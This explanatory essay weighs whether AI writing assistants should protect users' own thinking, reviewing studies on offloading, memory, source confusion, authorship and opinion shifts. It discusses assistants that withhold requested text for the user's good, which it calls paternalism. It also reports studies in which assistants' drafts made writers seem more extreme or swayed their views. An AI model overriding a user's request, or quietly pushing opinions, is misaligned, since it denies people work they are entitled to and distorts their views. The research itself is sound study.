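# Should AI assistants protect users' own thinking when asked to write for them?

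## What is handed over when an assistant writes for someone

An AI writing assistant is a chatbot or writing tool, built on a large language model, that produces or edits text on request. People ask such assistants for emails, essays, speeches and articles, and often send the results under their own names. Developers can build an assistant that just delivers the text, or one that tries to protect the user's thinking, for example by asking what the user wants to argue before drafting. Which design is better depends a good deal on what a person gives up when an assistant does the writing, and that varies between requests.

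Suppose four people ask an assistant for help with writing. A tenant whose heating has failed wants a letter of complaint to the landlord. A student wants an essay for a course. A son wants a eulogy for his father. A columnist has finished an opinion piece and wants only the grammar corrected.

A writer has to find ideas, take a position, put the material in order, phrase it and correct it, and a user can delegate any of these jobs without the others. The columnist delegates only correction. The tenant knows the facts and already has a position (the landlord must repair the heating), so the assistant mostly orders and phrases the material, though it may add an idea or two, such as a deadline for the repair. The student who pastes in only the essay question delegates all five jobs. An assistant can order and phrase the eulogy, but only the son and his family have the memories it needs, and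 without those memories the assistant can only produce sentences that would suit almost any father.

Even a correction can change a writer's position, as when a columnist writes that a minister "may have misled" parliament and the corrected version has "misled". The amount a person types also doesn't show how much of the thinking they did themselves. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which many students handed most of the writing process to an AI, from exploring the topic to revising the text. Students who stayed involved in the writing still left some of the work of finding ideas and forming opinions to the AI.

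### Offloading and surrender

In psychology, cognitive offloading means using physical action to reduce the mental processing a task requires (Risko and Gilbert, 2016, *Cognitive Offloading*). Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In the Psychonomic Society interview *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert gave the example of writing a shopping list. The definition does not imply harm. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, which describes a self-assessment tool for AI users, points out that people have long delegated thinking to notes, maps, calculators and one another, usually with good results. Alam worries only about delegating effort that a person may want to keep.

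An assistant's draft can contain decisions that the user has never considered, unlike a shopping list, which records decisions the shopper has already made. For this reason, *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats handing over beliefs as a special case of offloading. A belief, unlike a stored phone number, is a commitment that guides what the person goes on to infer and do. A student who takes a thesis from an assistant and then defends it in a seminar has offloaded a belief. A tenant who already believed in a complaint before asking an assistant to write the letter has not, however much of it the assistant wrote.

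Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, proposed the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's output as one's own judgment with minimal scrutiny. In their account, people who offload consult the tool about part of a problem and work its answer into their own reasoning. People who surrender have at most a brief intuition before they turn to the tool, and they accept its answer without checking it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on mathematics problems, uses the distinction to contrast calculators, which leave the reasoning to the student, with generative AI, which can take it over. An assistant that only fixes the columnist's commas still works much like a calculator, because it leaves the reasoning to the columnist.

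Shaw and Nave tested their idea with seven short puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the tempting first answer is wrong. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half its answers were wrong.

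The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is stronger evidence than the rate at which people followed bad advice, since some of them would have made the same mistake alone. It shows that the chatbot led people to miss answers they would otherwise have got right, but it does not measure how hard they thought before giving in. The figures also do not apply directly to writing, because each puzzle has one right answer and a eulogy does not. Shaw and Nave add that surrender is not always irrational, since deferring to a system may be the best policy when it is statistically better than the person.

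What a user hands over depends largely on what they do with the text once they have it. A tenant who checks the assistant's letter against the facts and strikes out an empty threat has offloaded some work, while one who signs it unread has surrendered their judgment. Both may have typed the same request, so an assistant with only the request cannot tell them apart.

### Producing a text and reading one

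Most users presumably read the draft they receive, but one thing they may lose by not writing it is a better memory of its content. Decades before chatbots, researchers found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which is called the generation effect.

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember words better when they generate them than when they read them. Twenty-four students at the University of Toronto each went through 100 index cards. One group read complete pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other group saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply the second word by following a rule, in this case that it be a synonym. Everyone said both words aloud, so the groups differed only in whether they had come up with the second word themselves. On a recognition test straight afterwards,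 the students who had generated the words did better and were more confident of their correct choices. Four further experiments found the same advantage.

Two of those experiments bear on writing with an assistant. In one, students also marked each word they recognized as generated or read, and they were right 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. This tested source memory, which is memory of where an idea or sentence came from rather than of the idea itself. In the other, Slamecka and Graf tested memory for the cue words as well as the answers. Generating an answer improved memory for the answer but not for the cue. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who types a prompt and reads the reply would get the memory benefit only for the prompt.

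The basic finding has held up well. A 2007 review by Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, also titled *The generation effect*, pooled 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 126 articles and found that the benefit varied with how tightly the task constrained the answer. Some of the experiments it discusses found larger benefits when people had more freedom, which would suggest a larger benefit from open-ended writing. Earlier findings on memory for source and context were more mixed.

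The evidence is less clear for whole texts than for single words. In *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, Schindler and Richter (2023) found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations, which extra time on the task did not explain, but they note that individual studies often fail to find it. Participants in this research also did not choose a thesis or look for examples. They filled in missing letters or put scrambled sentences back in order, and ended up with exactly the text that the comparison group had read. The generation effect makes it plausible that students remember an essay better for having written it, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

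### Scaffolding and substitution

In substitution, the assistant does the thinking or writing and the user receives the result. Scaffolding supports the user's own attempt, and the helper can withdraw it as the user becomes able to do without it.

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (1976), a study of how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid puzzle. In their account, scaffolding lets a child or novice do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". The tutor controls the parts of the task that are out of the child's reach, and the child concentrates on the rest. In a 2002 keynote address, *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, Wood listed some of the things a tutor does, such as choosing a manageable task, pointing out the features that matter, limiting the choices and giving reminders. Wood considered self-restraint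 a fundamental difficulty of teaching, because the tutor has to move "from doing, to guiding, to fading".

Wood illustrated this with two six-year-olds who had to decide whether they had enough money for an eraser costing 18 pence. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded that they did not. The girl picked up the coin, said that it was ten, and counted on slowly from there to 18. Then the boy counted for himself and got the same result. The next day he could do various similar tasks alone. The researchers had chosen the children because they were on the verge of grasping the idea, so the girl's help was well timed. Few requests to a writing assistant contain that much information about what the user is ready to learn.

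*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, identifies three features of scaffolding: contingency (the help responds to what the learner can currently do), fading, and the transfer of responsibility to the learner. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding*, Pea (2004) insists that scaffolding must fade. One of Pea's examples is a set of note cards with sentence openings that researchers in the 1980s gave young writers as a temporary aid. Pea calls help that never fades "distributed intelligence", in which a person and a tool accomplish something together and nobody expects the person to manage alone.

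Many supposedly educational features of assistants are not scaffolds in the original sense, because the support does not fade. An assistant that asks a student the same three questions before every essay, from the first week to the last, is one example. A columnist who has relied on a grammar checker for twenty years has no scaffold either, but may have no reason to want one.

In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) propose "scaffold, do not substitute" as a principle for AI in education and for any other AI system that mediates human thinking. They draw partly on 49 essays by secondary-school students in Switzerland, 26 of which described AI behavior that would support thinking instead of replacing it, such as asking critical questions without giving the answer. But the students were asked what it means to learn, so their essays are some evidence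 of what learners want from a tutor and hardly any of what a tenant wants when asking an assistant to write a letter about a broken boiler.

### What an assistant might protect

Skill is the most familiar thing a user might hand over. It is measured by how well the person later does the task without the assistant. Skill matters greatly for the student, whose course exists to build it, and much less for the tenant, who may never write another such letter. Users might also hand over their memory of what the text says, which can matter even if they don't want to write better. The tenant may have to repeat the complaint in front of an official, and the student may face an exam on the essay's subject.

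Research on writing mostly concerns the sense of authorship rather than legal ownership. The sense of authorship is how far a person feels that a text is their own work and says what they mean. This may matter most for the son, because he will speak the words aloud as his own. Opinions need a different kind of protection, because a user who began with a faint view or none may adopt whatever view the draft happens to express. The student is more at risk of this than the columnist, who settled on a position before opening the assistant.

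The variety of texts in a society belongs to no single user. Homogenization is the tendency of texts by different people to become more alike in style or content. A thousand mourners might each be satisfied with the eulogy an assistant wrote for them, even though the eulogies closely resembled one another, and none of the mourners could notice the resemblance.

An assistant can protect one of these things without protecting another. A eulogy that closely imitates the son's way of speaking may preserve his sense of authorship, even though he learns nothing about writing. Students in a class who work through the same guided exercise may all gain skill but arrive at the same thesis.

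### The responses open to an assistant

An assistant can respond to a request for writing in at least five ways. The eulogy shows how they differ.

| Response | What the assistant does when the son asks for a eulogy |
|---|---|
| Write it | Produces a complete eulogy from whatever he has supplied |
| Write it faithfully in the user's voice | Works from his notes, keeps his phrases and adds no feeling he has not expressed |
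| Offer another way of working | Delivers the eulogy and mentions that it could also help him build one from his own memories |
| Ask first | Asks what he most wants people to remember about his father, then drafts |
| Withhold the text | Gives him questions or an outline and leaves the writing to him |

Asking first can serve two purposes. A human speechwriter would ask the son the same question to get material for a better eulogy. The question may also make him think, and there is some support for asking it early. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) concludes from earlier research that help at the start of a task, when people set goals and break the work into parts, may keep them engaged with the material. Fan and colleagues report that learners were often less willing to reflect once they had a ready-made solution, which counts against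 making an offer only after the finished text. Neither point gives an assistant a reason to question the columnist, who has already done the early thinking.

Questions and prompts meant to preserve users' agency also take some of it away, which Fan and colleagues call a paradox. User agency is a person's capacity to form aims and views and to act on them, and it includes choosing what to delegate. An assistant that decides when and how its users should reflect takes away some of that choice.

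Withholding the text takes the most away from the user, unless the user asked the assistant to withhold it. Some of the students in Favero and colleagues' study wanted an AI that would question them and withhold the answer, and a student who chooses such a setting has exercised agency. When the user has asked for the text and the assistant withholds it for the user's benefit, the issue is paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for their own good.

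## Experiments on what writers remember

An assistant that asks questions before drafting, or withholds the draft, takes time and some control away from the user. That is hard to justify unless people lose something when the assistant simply writes for them. Poorer memory of the work is one of the easier losses to test. Two experiments with chatbots come closer to ordinary use than the research on the generation effect does. In one, students tried to quote essays they had finished minutes earlier. In the other, people tried to identify about a week later which ideas and sentences had been their own.

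### Quoting one's own essay

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people from five Boston-area universities into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays using only ChatGPT (GPT-4o), another could visit any website but not use a chatbot, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants chose one of three topics from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and had 20 minutes to write. An interviewer then asked them to quote a sentence from their essay without looking at it, and asked those with a tool how much of the essay was theirs.

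| Number out of 18 | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The first session's result became famous, and the difference was too large to plausibly be chance, even with groups of 18. The later sessions received less attention. By then participants knew the interviewer would ask for a quotation, and most of the ChatGPT users could give one. One of them complained that long sentences were hard to memorize, so at least some people were probably learning a line on purpose. In the third session, six ChatGPT users failed to give a quotation, compared with two in each of the other groups.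 If the tools made no difference, two groups of 18 would still differ by that much about a fifth of the time.

The first session therefore measured what people remembered when they weren't trying to. Those who wrote with ChatGPT remembered less of the wording, but they could remember a sentence when they had a reason to. A student who expects questions about an essay can remember more than the zero in the table would imply.

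The generation effect may not explain the whole difference. It fits the results for people with a search engine, who still composed their own sentences and quoted about as well as people with no tools. But people in the ChatGPT group used the chatbot in different ways. Half of them claimed the first essay as entirely their own, and one said that ChatGPT had only helped with checking grammar, yet none of these people could quote a sentence. Perhaps they had relied on the chatbot more than they admitted, or perhaps the researchers judged quotations strictly. In a published critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) ask for a fuller account of how the researchers matched quotations to essays.

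Stanković and colleagues also doubt that reciting one sentence is a good test of learning. A chatbot's sentences may be more complex and so harder to repeat, and understanding an argument matters more than repeating its words. The interviewers also asked participants to summarize their main points, which would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper gives no results for that question.

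The groups differed less on ownership than on quoting. In the first session, three ChatGPT users said the essay was not theirs at all, and nobody in the other groups said this. Yet fewer search engine users than ChatGPT users claimed full ownership. Stanković and colleagues point out that participants may simply have been reporting who did the work. Someone who pasted in half an essay and then says that half of it is theirs is reporting accurately, and has not necessarily lost any feeling of authorship.

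### What the brain recordings can show

Participants also wore a 32-electrode electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records small voltage changes at the scalp. Kosmyna and colleagues used the recordings to estimate connectivity, which is roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal that follows at another. They did this for all 1,024 pairings of electrodes and for several frequency bands, ranges of slower or faster rhythm that earlier research has linked to different kinds of mental work.

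The researchers counted 79 significant connections in the alpha band for the group without tools and 42 for the ChatGPT group. They associate this band with searching one's own memory for ideas. The counts were 65 and 29 in the theta band, associated with the load on working memory, and 78 and 31 in the slow delta band. They concluded that connectivity fell as outside help increased, with the search-engine group in between.

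Recordings like these can show that people's brains were doing different things while they wrote, which is believable because reading and pasting a chatbot's paragraph is a different activity from composing one. But they can't show which group was thinking better. In *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, a 2025 Scientific American news report, Kosmyna said that more connectivity may mean someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overloaded. Kosmyna and colleagues also interpret the measure in more than one way in their paper. Where connectivity fell among ChatGPT users in the third session, they suggest that the setup had become familiar and the brain more efficient. Scalp electrodes are also poor at locating activity deep in the brain, including in the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

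A "significant connection" here is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the counts don't measure how strong the connections were in absolute terms. According to Stanković and colleagues, the same kind of count is higher for the ChatGPT group than for the group without tools in the beta band, which researchers often link to focused attention. The ordering of the three groups also doesn't hold in the theta band, where total connectivity was higher with ChatGPT than with a search engine (0.920 against 0.826).

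Stanković and colleagues object most strongly to the statistics. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but the study had only 54 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance, a standard test for differences between groups. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a thousand tests would yield about 50 false positives if the tools had no effect. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently. These objections weaken the EEG findings much more than the quoting result from the first session, which rests on one simple comparison and a very large difference.

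### What the fourth session can support

Kosmyna and colleagues use "cognitive debt", their paper's most widely repeated phrase, for a condition in which repeated reliance on a system such as ChatGPT replaces the effort of independent thinking, later weakening critical inquiry and creativity. To detect such a debt, researchers have to study people after the tool is taken away, which Kosmyna and colleagues did only in the fourth session.

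Eighteen of the 54 participants came back for a later session. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and the other nine did the reverse. Each chose a topic they had already written about. The former ChatGPT users showed less brain connectivity in the alpha and beta bands than the unaided group had at its peak in earlier sessions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the former ChatGPT users were less engaged.

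The result depends heavily on which essays are compared. The unaided group's connectivity had risen sharply between its first and second essays, presumably because people had got used to the task. The former ChatGPT users wrote their first unaided essay of the study in the fourth session, and their connectivity was typically higher in every frequency band than the unaided group's had been on its first essay. That comparison is also imperfect, because the former ChatGPT users already knew the topic and the routine. Nobody wrote a fourth essay on an old topic with the same tool as before, so the effect of switching tools cannot be separated from the effect of repeating a topic. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, raised the problem of repeated topics in the Scientific American report, and also found it puzzling that connectivity rose when people who had been writing unaided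 switched to the chatbot.

The paper reports the quoting results from this session in two contradictory ways. In the results section, seven of the nine people now using ChatGPT failed to quote anything, and seven of the nine now writing alone quoted correctly. The discussion section reverses the groups, attributing the failures to the former ChatGPT users who were now writing alone. In the abstract, too, the people who had switched to ChatGPT had better recall. Stanković and colleagues noticed this serious contradiction. If the results section is right, memory depended on the tool people had just used, and past use of ChatGPT did no visible damage. The discussion's version, in which past use impaired memory for an essay people had written entirely by themselves, is the only one that supports the idea of a debt.

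A less noticed result may be more informative because it concerns a lasting difference in memory. All nine people who had written without tools recognized all three of their earlier topics, compared with three of the nine who had used ChatGPT. The 18 participants were volunteers who happened to be available. Together with the rest of the session, this result gives researchers a reason to test whether people do better by writing alone before they use an assistant, but it does not show that using ChatGPT weakens later thinking.

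Kosmyna and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to the critique, but they had already urged caution. On the study's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they call their conclusions preliminary. They write of "a likely decrease in learning skills" in the paper, but only of exploring potential changes on the website. In their online *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they answer "No!" to whether language models make people dumber, and ask journalists not to write of "harm" or "damage".

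### Remembering whose idea it was

A person may remember a text but forget who thought of it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this second kind of memory, called source memory, in a preregistered experiment with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants first proposed five ideas, each a few keywords long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas. They worked alone on half the ideas and half the sentences, and used a chatbot running GPT-4.1-mini for the rest. This produced four combinations: both parts alone, both with AI, only the idea with AI, and only the sentence with AI.

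About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study would test their memory. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

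| How the person had worked | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and sentence alone | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Idea with AI, sentence alone | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Idea alone, sentence with AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Idea and sentence with AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these differences mainly as changes in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Compared with working alone throughout, the odds of being right about an idea's source were 95 percent lower when the idea came from AI and the person wrote the sentence, and 86 percent lower when the person had the idea and AI wrote the sentence. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time, for example, has odds of 9. Cutting those odds by 95 percent leaves 0.45, which means being right about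 31 percent of the time. In the study, accuracy fell from 92.4 to 37.7 percent.

Odds can also make a modest change look large. The odds of correctly remembering the source of a sentence fell by 65 percent when only the idea came from AI and by 63 percent when only the sentence did, which means accuracy fell from about 92 percent to about 80 percent.

The 37.7 percent figure is worse than guessing, since there were only two possible answers. When people had put an idea from the chatbot into their own words, they usually claimed later that the idea was theirs. This is a problem for the common advice to brainstorm with AI and then do the writing oneself. People who worked that way remembered the content almost as well as people who had worked alone, but they often forgot that the idea had come from the chatbot.

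Psychologists explain such errors by the way people judge where a memory came from. People rarely store the source itself, so they infer it from features of the memory, such as how the text looked on the page or how much effort they recall putting in. Explaining an idea in one's own words leaves a memory of effort, which later feels like a memory of having had the idea. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a second model to separate remembering from guessing, and estimated that participants remembered the source of 39 percent of the ideas they recognized and 62 percent of the sentences. When guessing, participants tended to credit themselves for ideas and the AI for sentences.

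Participants identified the sources of the idea and the sentence more accurately when they had used AI for both than when they had used it for only one, and the researchers advise people who rely on memory to work one way throughout. At the test, participants saw the sentence but not the original keywords. Anyone who judged from the style that a chatbot had written the sentence, and assumed that the idea also came from a chatbot, would have been right about both when the sources matched and wrong about one when they differed. More than half of the participants said they had used clues such as tone and grammar. Some of the advantage of consistent use may therefore come from inferring the source from style rather than remembering it, which would weaken the support for the researchers' advice. People who used AI for both parts also had the poorest memory of having worked on the sentence at all.

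Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they had used AI for the idea and written the sentence themselves, their confidence about the idea's source averaged 80 out of 100, but they were right less than 40 percent of the time. In these cases they were, if anything, slightly more confident when they were wrong. At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. If an assistant helped with the work, a writer's certainty that an idea was their own is weak evidence that it was.

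This evidence is much stronger than the essay study's because the experiment had more than three times as many people and tested each of them in all four conditions. But it concerns single sentences about problems the researchers had chosen. In the AI conditions, participants could only paste the chatbot's text and delete parts of it, whereas people with a real draft often rewrite it. Some participants said that sources were easier to remember on topics they already knew well, so a columnist writing about a familiar subject may remember sources better than a student new to a subject. Participants also couldn't reopen their chats, though most users of an assistant can.

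### Where forgetting matters

These memory errors most directly affect people's ability to disclose their use of AI. If a university asks students which parts of an essay involved AI, weeks after they wrote it, many honest students would answer incorrectly. They could also credit AI with their own ideas. When people had supplied the idea and AI had written the sentence, they made this mistake in more than a third of cases. Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing tools keep a record of who contributed what. Asking users to reflect before they write would not solve this problem, since the people who developed the chatbot's ideas in their own words had done some thinking and still forgot where the ideas came from.

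But forgetting only partly explains why disclosure is rare. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites an analysis in which about 70 percent of academic journals had AI policies, while only about 0.1 percent of the articles examined since 2023 disclosed any AI use. Most authors presumably remember whether they used an assistant, even if they forget which sentence it wrote.

Neither experiment tested whether writers could defend their texts, and being unable to quote a sentence is weak evidence that someone cannot explain the argument around it. Mirończuk argues that researchers must be able to "understand, justify, and defend" their claims, and that an accurate statement about AI use does not show that they can. They need not have been able to produce the work from scratch. By that standard, whether a student can defend a thesis in a seminar may not depend on whether they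 remember that it came from a chatbot.

The same gap limits what the experiments can show about learning. If students can't recall their essay's argument a week later, the assignment has partly failed, but forgetting the exact wording does little harm. The poor quoting in the first session and the weaker recognition of sentences made entirely with AI suggest that people who delegate the writing remember less of the material, but how much of the argument they forget is still unknown.

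For many requests, forgetting does almost no harm. The tenant lived through the weeks without heating and will remember them whoever wrote the letter. If an official asks about the repair deadline that the assistant added, the tenant can check a copy of the letter. The columnist doesn't need to remember which commas the assistant moved, and Mirończuk counts language editing as routine delegation, which does not ordinarily affect the author's judgment. The son can read the eulogy from the page. He has more reason to be careful if the assistant suggests a trait or an incident that he then develops in his own words, because participants in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment most often mistook the chatbot's ideas for their own when they had worked that way. None of them was writing about a parent, but the son could come to remember his father partly through a suggestion he no longer recognizes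 as the assistant's.

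## Experiments on authorship and opinion

A son who reads a eulogy that an assistant wrote for him may know every fact in it and still feel that it is someone else's speech. He lacks a sense of authorship, which researchers usually call psychological ownership.

That feeling is separate from declared authorship, which is whose name a person puts to the text, and both are separate from whether the person holds the view the text expresses. The tenant may feel no authorship of the complaint but still sign it and believe what it says. A student may feel like the full author of an essay whose thesis came from an on-screen suggestion. Researchers have measured all three, but rarely in the same experiment.

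### The AI ghostwriter effect

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards to a friend, as if visiting New York, and post them on a blog-style website. Each person wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft by changing up to 30 words, chose one of three AI postcards, and received one they could not alter. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the AI texts.

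Participants then marked who each text should belong to on a line from "me" to "AI". They placed all three AI postcards much closer to the AI end than the one they had written themselves. Yet when the website asked for an author's name, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI for each kind of AI postcard. Draxler and colleagues called this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people do not regard the text as theirs but publish it under their own names.

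The design of the form probably explains much of why participants didn't name the AI as an author. In the first study, they typed an author's name into an empty box. In a second study, 96 people picked authors from a menu that included AI, and 71 of them named it. The studies differed in other ways too, but an empty box on a postcard prompts people to sign their own name, so leaving out the AI there is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. In the first study, 17 of the 30 participants said that labelling AI texts should not be mandatory. One of them called the AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", while a participant who disagreed felt that hiding it was "a bit like cheating".

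The second study also compared AI with a human ghostwriter. Each participant received two postcards and was told that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha had written the other, though GPT-3 had written both. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the text attributed to the AI, and fewer of them credited the AI (71) than the human (79). Draxler and colleagues conclude that people exploit an AI more readily than a person, and some participants said that a human ghostwriter's feelings could be hurt.

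But a gap of eight people is small, and the statistic reported for it cannot be right. The researchers used a McNemar test, which counts only people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. When the totals differ by eight, the test statistic cannot exceed 8, but they report 31.92. The safer conclusion is that people often fail to credit ghostwriters of either kind.

Readers and writers also disagree about when writers need to disclose AI use. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people short descriptions of imaginary writing situations. People who took the reader's perspective thought disclosure more necessary than people who took the writer's. When the writer had let the AI lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. The writer's amount of effort made no significant difference.

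### Control, style and the feeling of authorship

In the first postcard study, people who felt more in control of a text also tended to say that it belonged to them, but the relation was weak. Ten more points of control on the 100-point scale went with about two more points of ownership. People felt more in control when they could edit a postcard than when they could only choose or receive one, but ownership did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The study therefore supports a link between ownership and feeling in control, but it does not show that being able to change 30 words makes a text feel like one's own.

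Personalizing the model's style made no detectable difference to participants' sense of ownership. All participants supplied samples of their writing, and the researchers trained the model on those samples for half of them. The resulting postcards were measurably closer to those participants' own writing. One explanation is that people come to feel that something is theirs by making and controlling it, and a good imitation of their style gives them nothing more to do. The test was weak, however, because each group had only 15 people. Everyone had also been led to believe that the texts were personalized, so the study compared real personalization only with imagined personalization.

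A larger experiment, in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), did find an effect of style. Its 176 participants wrote an email alone, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. Although the suggestions were at most one sentence long and appeared only on request, participants rated their sense of ownership about one point lower on a seven-point scale for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Some of this drop could come from the kind of document, since everyone wrote the email alone and the other two with AI. The comparison of styles avoids this problem because a randomly chosen half of the participants received suggestions fitted to a sample of their own writing. They reported 0.43 points more ownership than the other half.

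Those participants also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI, so they felt more like the authors even though they wrote less of the text themselves. Better stylistic fit is the obvious reason for the stronger feeling of authorship, but only they had provided a writing sample, and knowing that the tool was using it may have contributed.

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written short story when they had written a longer prompt, often with more details of the plot. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), they tried to get people to write more by making short prompts tedious to send. The 29 participants had to hold down the send button for up to a minute, or move a slider up and down as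 many as 225 times, unless they had typed at least 150 words. They wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership than with an ordinary send button, but they also reported more effort and frustration. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may account for part of the change.

In a follow-up with 30 people, the tool also suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts again grew longer, but people's sense of ownership did not rise. This fits the idea that ownership depends more on the writer's own ideas than on the number of words, although an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect.

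These experiments support the first half of the ghostwriter effect, that people feel less like the author when AI supplies the text. They do not test the second half, because neither team asked participants whose name should appear. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), a survey, offers some support for the second half. It found that people's willingness to mention AI depended more on their colleagues' attitudes than on how much they felt the work was theirs. One respondent was proud of a piece of work but would be careful about disclosing the AI's part because "there is a stigma". So people hide AI use whether or not they feel like the author.

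### Approving a text that someone else wrote

Most people who send an assistant's draft have presumably read and approved it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how well such approval ensures that the text reflects the writer's opinion. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

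Participants changed the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. They had already written their own paragraphs, so saving effort cannot explain this preference. Some people evidently find that a text they did not write expresses their view better than their own writing does. For them, not feeling like the author would be weak evidence that the text misrepresents them.

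But to other people who read both versions without knowing their origin, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions. Writers said they would dislike seeming more extreme, yet they still approved the paragraphs. The researchers call these differences distortions, but some of the AI versions may have stated the writer's position more accurately, since a clumsy paragraph can understate a view. The effects were smaller, but did not disappear, when the AI started from the writer's whole paragraph. A columnist who asks for more than corrections could therefore sound more certain than intended.

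In a second study, with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but they edited the AI text no more often than the others and liked it no less. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position also had no clear effect. Generating several drafts and selecting the one that a separate model predicted would stay closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by more than half. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text also fell, from 59 to 49 percent.

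### Suggestions that carry an opinion

Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appeared to others, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large experiment on that question (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favor social media for one group and criticize it for the other.

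People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few people simply accepted whatever the assistant suggested, and on average they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help from it. The assistants had more influence on people who finished quickly, but they also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

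In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of participants who had used the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, while the posts shifted by 0.5, so many participants had probably published arguments that they only partly believed.

Only 10 percent of people thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, and 30 percent did when it disagreed. Most did not think the assistant had affected their argument. One weakness is that the researchers asked people for their earlier opinion only at the end, when the assistant might already have affected their memory of it.

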